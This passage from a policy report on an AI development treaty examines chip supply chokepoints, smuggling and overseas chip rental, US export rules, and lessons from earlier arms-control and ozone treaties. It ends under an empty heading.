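Some of these steps have almost no alternative suppliers. ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by TSMC.

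A small group of suppliers could deny a buyer advanced AI chips by controlling one essential step in making them, but the group would need more members than the United States and China. If only those two signed a treaty, Nvidia would have to obey it, but a company in Saudi Arabia could design its own chip, pay TSMC in Taiwan to make it and buy the memory from SK Hynix in South Korea. If Taiwan refused the order, Samsung could make the chip in South Korea. If both countries refused, the company could try to build its own factory with Dutch and Japanese machines. That would take years, but a halt on AI development might have to last for decades. A treaty between the United States and China that relied on controlling chips would therefore need help from at least Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

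A country can help deny these means without signing the treaty. The United States applies its export law to many goods made abroad with American technology, and Taiwanese and South Korean factories depend on American machines and software. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended that law to more foreign-made items. The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. When Washington tightened its rules again in November 2026, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to some Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

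So American law can quickly change what foreign companies do. But the 2024 rules exempted chipmaking equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which have similar controls, so the United States relies on the Japanese and Dutch governments to restrict those shipments.

### Where the chips are now

Blocking new sales does not remove the chips that other countries already have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

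These figures are more useful than the UN panel's shares of 75 and 15 per cent for the two countries. The panel's figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large clusters. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the data on such clusters cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

If countries outside the United States and China held 18 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, they had the equivalent of about 4 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at that time, which implies a total of about 22 million. Four million would be enough for 4,000 clusters of 1,000, each able to finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month.

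But many of those chips belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government can give orders to those companies wherever they keep their chips, although a host government could seize the building.

#### Host countries

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps which countries host AI hardware that customers can rent from public cloud companies. It separates countries with hardware suited to training from those with hardware that can only run models and those with neither. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a count of 132 hubs in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training and nine of which had only hardware for running models.

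The United States had 26 hubs, China had 22 and European Union countries had 27 in total. Singapore had six, and South Korea, Australia and South Africa had four each, according to iAfrica. Brazil was the only South American country with a hub, and South Africa was the only African one.

This survey is a better guide to where a treaty would need inspectors than to who has the most power. It counts small and enormous hubs equally and leaves out private clusters. It also gives little information about who controls each site. The NZ Herald reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Foreign companies own all four of South Africa's hubs.

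New projects are changing where AI computing power is located. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts. Bug's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian summary of Epoch's cluster data, describes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as having few but extremely powerful clusters. The summary's totals are so large that they probably include planned sites. Epoch warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

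Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has 16 of the country's 27 new data centres, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Many of the customers there are Chinese.

### Smuggling through third countries

Epoch estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

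Epoch based that figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000.

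The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch thinks investigators may detect anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of diversion, and it based its central figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which allegedly sent most of it to China through brokers. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly state that $510 million of servers arrived there.

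In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch cites. Nobody has publicly established where the other roughly 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced diverted chips through trade records, says the company's owners may have ties to China.

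Customs records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing two countries' records is an easy way to look for diversion, but it works only if at least one of them records the goods honestly.

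#### What a smaller country would need

For a treaty, the smallest documented smuggling deals may matter more than the total smuggled. China wants millions of chips, so losing a large part of its supply hurts it even if many get through. But a country could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with 1,000 H100s, about 0.15 per cent of what Epoch thinks China has smuggled. One broker in Epoch's list arranged a single $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff.

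China does have advantages that most countries lack, since selling the banned chips is legal there and reporters have found dozens of dealers. Sellers might also fear a joint American and Chinese investigation more than the current American one. Still, a government that needed only 1,000 chips could get them from one dishonest supplier, without a market of dealers.

Preventing such a deal depends heavily on the countries the chips pass through, as stopping nuclear smuggling did. American officials can refuse a shipment at home, but they cannot search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's permission. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If inspectors could compare those figures with the chips on the racks, they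 would notice a loss the size of Megaspeed's much sooner.

The United States now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. It also threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Of those five countries, only Singapore has signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten members of Pax Silica promised to work together against smuggling, as VOA reports.

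### Renting chips abroad

A developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre, send its data there and download the trained model, so it does not need to own chips or import them. The US export bureau used to advise that selling computing power this way fell outside its rules because no hardware or software reached the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

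Chinese companies used this heavily. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the power suitable for training its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It calls these numbers illustrative. iG reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a slightly higher total share of about 24 per cent by the end of 2026, with three quarters of it in South-East Asia.

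Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. The Malaysian and Indonesian governments could therefore inspect nearly all of this tracked capacity. Epoch's count leaves out sites it cannot track, however. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that deals in Japan and data centres in Finland used by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may also fall under the new American rules.

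#### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict these rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that arrived earlier if a data centre begins to use them this way. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

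The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s.

Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit and still reach the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. A company from India or Türkiye could rent as much as it liked, because the rule applies only to customers from embargoed countries and Macau. The rule is meant to protect the American lead over China. To serve a safety treaty, it would need a lower limit and would need to cover customers from every country outside the treaty.

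The rule also does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company might rent chips in Virginia. It exempts computers used only to recommend products or videos, which could matter a great deal if officials interpret that broadly. One company, probably ByteDance according to ChinaTalk, provides 69 per cent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites.

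ChinaTalk estimates from a model that, by the end of 2028, the rule would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month for each tenth of the rented capacity it blocked, and by five to six months if it blocked half. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because developers can also learn from American models' answers.

Chip rental is easier to interrupt than smuggling, because a data centre can close a customer's account but smuggled chips are hard to recover. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

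A foreign operator has less reason to obey Washington. If it ignores the new rule, the main threat is that it could lose access to future chips. That threat is strong while data centres are expanding, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But if a country had already lost access to new chips for refusing to join a treaty, the threat would no longer work on its operators, so the parties would need other penalties or a host government willing to close the account itself.

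### Making chips without the usual suppliers

China shows how hard it is to replace the foreign suppliers. It has a huge electronics industry and strong reasons to build its own AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has used foreign stockpiles, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese factories produce more memory, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will become the main problem. Epoch expects them to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

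This is the strongest evidence in favour of denial. If China cannot catch up with Nvidia by then, Brazil or Nigeria is very unlikely to do so. But the result depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan continuing to restrict what they sell. Denial also depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, because a country far behind Nvidia could still have enough chips to build one.

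Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that one of Huawei's best chips, the Ascend 910C, performs about 60 per cent as well as an Nvidia H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If that ratio held for training, about 1,700 of them could do the work of 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China. China could therefore supply another country with enough chips for a forbidden training run even if every other maker refused. A chip ban would be seriously weakened if China did not take part, but a treaty between the United States and China could prevent that.

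### What chip control cannot reach

Chip control does much less to stop someone from running a published model. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). Even a model that large could run on about a dozen H100s at half a byte per parameter, which is about 1.6 per cent of what the new American rule lets a Chinese company rent.

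Such models are popular in countries that have few chips of their own. The Wire China reports that developers in Indonesia tend to choose the cheapest model even when they think Anthropic's models are better. American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face has fallen from 60 to 16 per cent in four years, mainly because of low-cost Chinese alternatives.

To stop people from running a dangerous model on a dozen chips, the parties would have to control ordinary commercial hardware in every country, including hardware people already own. Chip control is more useful before such a model is published, because for some years it can limit how many countries have developers able to train one. That effect will weaken as the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

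### The states that chip control needs

| Role | States | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Refuse to supply non-parties with chips, memory or chipmaking machines |
| Hosts | The 33 countries in the Oxford count, and others with large data centres, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states | Identify customers, admit inspectors and close accounts |
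| Transit points | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the American list | Check shipments and look for missing chips |

Many of these states appear in more than one row, so the full list comes to roughly 40, far fewer than the 97 that would make a majority of the UN's 193 members. Chip control therefore needs far more than two countries but not most of them, and what it needs from each differs greatly. The six makers have to cooperate from the beginning, because any one of them could supply parts or machines that would help an outsider.

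The parties could begin with the 24 host countries that have hardware for training AI. They could reach some sites through the American and Chinese companies that run them, but would need the host government's help to deal with local owners and to carry out unannounced inspections.

The list of transit points is the least stable. If Malaysia began to count every chip, a broker could set up a company in a country with weaker customs checks and send the next shipment there. American officials can already add countries to their licensing list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A treaty would need a similar power, and almost any country with a port or an airport might eventually be on its list. But a transit state would only have to check cargo and share records, and it could agree to that without accepting the treaty's other duties.

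## What earlier treaties show about wide membership

Chip control might eventually need help from almost any country with a port, and misuse could begin almost anywhere once someone publishes a dangerous model. Governments have faced similar problems with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They wrote treaties open to every state, and most of these treaties now include nearly every state. Some also have strong rules, but others have had much less effect despite their wide membership.

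In all, 197 states can join such treaties: the 193 UN members, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue.

| Treaty | States that are parties | Condition for entry into force | Time from opening to entry into force | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 197 | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption | 16 months | Reports of production and trade |
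| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Any 65 states | 4 years 3 months | Inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 192 | The United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 189 | The same three and 19 others | 3 years | None beyond voluntary reports in practice |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 179 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Monitoring stations, but no inspections yet |
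| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 75 | Any 50 states | 3 years 4 months | Relies on existing nuclear inspections |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties to that treaty. The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes from Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*. That count leaves out North Korea and includes the Cook Islands and Niue, which New Zealand's ratification covers.

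### Trade limits and payments

The Montreal Protocol controls substances that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. When the treaty was signed in 1987, a government had good reasons to stay out. A repaired ozone layer would protect its people whether or not it joined, and its factories could sell CFCs to countries that had cut their own production.

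The protocol's trade rules removed much of that advantage. An early wording in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of entry into force, and later to ban imports of listed products that contained them. A country outside the protocol could still make CFCs for itself, but its refrigerator makers risked losing foreign customers. Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) describes how South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined when it saw what exclusion from foreign markets would cost.

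The parties could exempt a non-party that proved it was following the rules. This gave Taiwan, which could not join because of its disputed status, a reason to comply.

Poorer countries also wanted help with the cost. The original text gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten extra years to make their cuts, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund that would pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

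The Montreal Protocol's rules became stricter as its membership grew. In 1987 the parties promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 the rich countries had agreed to stop almost all use by 1996. The parties can tighten limits on a listed substance by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds even those that voted against it. They need new ratifications only to add a substance.

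The Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy case, however. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could afford to develop substitutes. The United States also expected cutting CFCs to prevent so many skin cancers that it would have gained from doing so even if other countries had done much less.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses trade in a similar way. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas. It is on Schedule 2, and no party has been allowed to sell it to a non-party since 2000. Phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in large amounts, is on Schedule 3, so a party may export it to a non-party only with a certificate of how the buyer will use it.

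The United States had helped to write the convention but joined only under pressure from this rule and a deadline. By early 1997 enough other countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect on 29 April. American chemical companies warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if their country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

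The Chemical Weapons Convention has both wide membership and serious checks. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that members declare their relevant sites and chemicals, and inspectors regularly visit military and industrial sites to verify the declarations. A member can also request a challenge inspection of another member, though none has ever done so. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of members' declared stockpiles.

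Inspectors can miss what a government does not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators from the OPCW, which implements the treaty, later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after that. The OPCW is still trying to eliminate what remains of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

The convention's history also gives some support to the view that the two leading powers should move first. The United States and the Soviet Union held by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. In 1990, during the wider negotiations, they signed their own agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks.

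### Civil technology in return for restraint

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

France and China had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but they did not join until 1992. The treaty could take effect without them because its entry-into-force rule named only the three governments that would keep its official records.

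Access to civil nuclear technology was a weaker reward for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than it looked, because some states got it without joining. India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules, but in 2008 the group made an exception for India. India can now buy civil nuclear technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty.

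North Korea was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 17 years before it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice to leave, and nothing in it makes a departing state give up the materials and skills it acquired as a member.

Many other members think the five recognised powers have not kept their side of the bargain. According to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) 2026*, the 2026 review conference closed in May without agreement, as the previous two had. States have mostly stayed in the treaty despite these disputes, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

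#### The Khan network

The most useful test of weak links in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the smuggling business that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, ran until 2003. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a uranium enrichment company, and took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs to make bomb material. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

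Libya had few engineers who could make centrifuges, so it ordered parts for about 10,000 of them from the network. A Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, handled much of the trade through a computer company there. He placed a large order with Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory in Malaysia, where a Swiss engineer supervised the work. The factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The parts went to Dubai and then towards Libya.

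In October 2003, after a tip from American and British intelligence, officials diverted a German-owned ship to the Italian port of Taranto and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Libya gave up the programme two months later.

Pakistan had never joined the NPT, but Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Libya were all parties. The network could operate in member countries where officials did not check what a factory made or what a trader shipped, and joining the treaty had not created such checks. Malaysia and the Emirates were also outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its export rules did not apply there.

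The case supports the argument that a few careless countries can undermine everyone else. It also shows that a small group of capable countries can do a lot, since intelligence services from only a handful of countries exposed the network. But they took many years to stop it, and by then Iran and North Korea already had the designs.

#### Binding every state without a treaty

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. Twelve weeks later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which bound all 191 UN members at the time. None had to sign or ratify anything, because the Council used its power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to impose duties on every member. All 15 Council members, including Pakistan, voted in favour.

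UN Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses the gap that A. Q. Khan's associates had used. It requires every state to make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard dangerous materials and control exports, brokering and goods in transit. No other weapons agreement has covered so many states so quickly.

The resolution's duties are vague, however. It requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" controls but does not define that phrase. A committee collects reports and assists governments that request help. The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. Malaysia did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2010, six years after the vote.

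Some governments also objected to the method. The Council had usually given orders about a particular conflict, but this time its 15 members wrote a general law for everyone else. The five members with a veto made sure that the law placed no new limits on their own arsenals.

### Broad treaties with little power

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its 189 parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council, but it has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. A support unit with four posts serves the whole treaty, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document for a UN conference (2025).

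Each party should send the others a yearly report on its laboratories and biodefence work. A record 113 parties did so for 2024, but about 40 per cent did not, and nobody checks whether the reports are accurate.

The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that a party that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to make allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

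Without inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, from running an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted this in 1992.

The convention has lacked inspections from the beginning, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union shaped the text, so wide membership did not cause this weakness. But the convention now has 189 parties that decide by consensus, which makes the weakness very hard to fix. Talks on a system to check compliance collapsed in 2001, and governments did not agree to resume that work until December 2022, according to the Philippine Mission in Geneva's *States agree to restart talks on enhancing bioweapons ban*. In December 2025 the parties could not agree even on a programme of work for their annual meeting, according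 to the report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties. By September 2026 the negotiators had five working days left to finish their recommendations for next year's review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The support unit still sees a benefit in adding members. Biological weapons are relatively easy to develop and hide, and the unit argues that wider membership leaves fewer places where "bioterrorists can work with impunity". That is true if the new members pass and enforce laws against such work, which the treaty requires but nobody verifies.

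#### When 44 states each hold a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a different problem because it takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The list was meant to ensure that the ban covered every country that might be able to build a nuclear bomb.

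Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia cited the American failure to ratify as a reason.

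Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in the summer of 2026. Nine states that are not on the list, including Nepal, Saudi Arabia and Mauritius, have yet to ratify, but ratification by all nine would not bring the treaty into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect even before entering into force. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* reports that the treaty's organisation has 307 certified facilities in its monitoring system. These facilities monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions, and sample the air for radioactive traces. They detected all six of North Korea's tests. No other country is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

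#### When the states that matter stay away

The negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban avoided that problem by setting terms that gave no nuclear power a way to delay it. The ban took effect 90 days after any 50 states had ratified it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that they had 9,745 warheads available for use at the start of that year. That number has risen every year since 2017, when the treaty opened for signature.

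Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable. Norwegian People's Aid notes that the treaty has gained members about as fast as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention had at a similar age. The head of the campaign behind the treaty claimed some credit for a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and for wider French compensation to test victims. These are gains for the people concerned, but neither Britain nor France has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

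### The theory of breadth against depth

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett gave an early mathematical explanation of why large treaties often achieve little. He modeled a treaty that no higher authority could enforce and found that it could keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately.

In a simplified example, 100 identical countries can each cut their pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1, so no country will act alone. Three countries would gain by acting together, since each would get 3 and pay 2.5. All three stay, because if one left, the other two would each get 2 and pay 2.5, and they would stop cutting.

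A fourth member would be tempted to leave. It would save 2.5 and lose only 1, because the other three would carry on without it. The treaty therefore stops at three members and produces a total gain of about 290 for the world, compared with 9,750 under full cooperation.

If the cost is 89.5 instead, the same reasoning gives a treaty with 90 members. But cooperation matters least in this case. Each cut costs nearly as much as it is worth, so even full cooperation would gain the world only 1,050.

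A penalty for staying outside changes the result. Suppose the members can impose a loss *t* on each country that is not in the treaty. By leaving, a country saves *c* but loses *b* and *t*, so it stays if

*t* > *c* − *b*.

With a cost of 2.5, any penalty above 1.5 keeps all 100 countries in the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked roughly this way. Members also had to be willing to impose the penalty, and they were, partly because banning CFC imports protected their own companies from competitors that had not made the cuts.

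*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested the idea for climate policy with a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Club members agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, the club was unstable. With a tariff of a few per cent, a large and stable club could form around a moderate carbon price. A high carbon price was much harder to sustain, and at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. This matches the formula above, in which a stricter treaty raises *c* and therefore needs a larger *t*.

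Negotiators in other fields have considered restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* suggests that the parties to a plastics treaty should consider banning all plastic imports from non-parties, to stop those countries from benefiting without contributing.

#### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised a related doubt in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his coauthors replied that states may comply because the promises are easy to keep. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Members of a deeper treaty have more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger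 enforcement.

Norwegian People's Aid finds that 152 states already act in line with all the prohibitions in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, about twice as many as have joined it. Most of the rest could ratify it without changing their defence policy. None of the 43 states whose conduct conflicts with the treaty is a party.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers argued that a group can reach deeper cooperation if it begins with the states most willing to accept strict rules and admits others later. If everyone joins at the start, the least willing members hold down the common standard.

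Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that wide membership conflicts with strict standards only if a treaty holds every member to the same standard. Each reluctant member then lowers the standard for everyone. If members can accept different duties, a reluctant country can join on easier terms without weakening the others' duties. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving poorer countries extra time to comply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons, though this has caused lasting resentment.

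The six treaties fit Gilligan's view better than the rule that wide membership makes a treaty weak. The chemical and ozone treaties have nearly every state as a member and impose real obligations, while the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has the fewest members and has had little effect on the arsenals it prohibits. Powerful states' willingness to accept limits explains more of this difference than the number of members does. Wide membership does the most harm when decisions require consensus, because one government out of 189 can then stop the others from strengthening a weak treaty.

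### What carries over to AI

AI chips resemble the goods for which trade limits have worked, because countries outside the treaty want them and a few countries control the supply. A treaty could ban chip sales to non-parties from its first day and, like the Montreal Protocol, make an exception for a state that proves it is following the rules. That exception would suit Taiwan, which could not easily join the Montreal Protocol and would have the same difficulty with an AI treaty.

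A country without large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit on training, so its *c* is close to zero and it might join without the threat of penalties. For the United States or China, *c* could be enormous. An AI treaty could therefore gain 150 members quickly and still affect frontier models no more than the nuclear ban has affected warheads.

#### Choosing when the treaty begins

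Negotiators could borrow Montreal's rule and let an AI treaty take effect once its parties have a set share of the world's AI computing power. On Epoch AI's estimates, about 72 per cent of that power is in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. Those shares determine who could block the treaty:

- With a threshold of 18 per cent or less, the other countries could start without either power if enough of them joined.
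- Above 28 per cent, nothing could happen without the United States.
- Above 90 per cent, the United States and China would each have a veto.

A two-thirds rule like Montreal's would be a bad choice for an AI treaty, because the United States could bring the treaty into force alone and no group could do so without it. No country accounted for close to two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. The middle-power proposal avoids this problem by counting output and population instead.

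An AI treaty could bind both the United States and China from the start by listing states that must ratify before it takes effect, but the test-ban treaty shows the danger of a long list. If the list named the 33 countries that host rentable AI hardware, any one of them could hold up the rest for decades. If it named only the United States and China, only those two could block the treaty. Each could also ratify on condition that its duties begin only when the other's do.

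Whatever the rule, the parties would need a quick way to change the limits. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, a limit that is safe when diplomats write it could be useless by the time 100 parliaments have ratified a new one. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote would solve that problem if the United States and China accepted being outvoted.

#### A Security Council resolution on AI

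The UN Security Council could act on AI as it did after Khan's confession, if at least nine of its 15 members voted in favour and none of the permanent five used a veto. Such a resolution could require every state to make catastrophic misuse of AI a crime, control chip exports and report incidents. It would apply even to countries that might take years to ratify a treaty.

A similar Security Council resolution on AI would probably do less about frontier laboratories. Resolution 1540 applies to people and organisations that act without lawful authority from any state, and a company with a government licence to train a model would fall outside a similar definition. The American government has also told the Council that it opposes global governance of AI, so for now even a modest resolution might fail.

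#### Where the comparison breaks down

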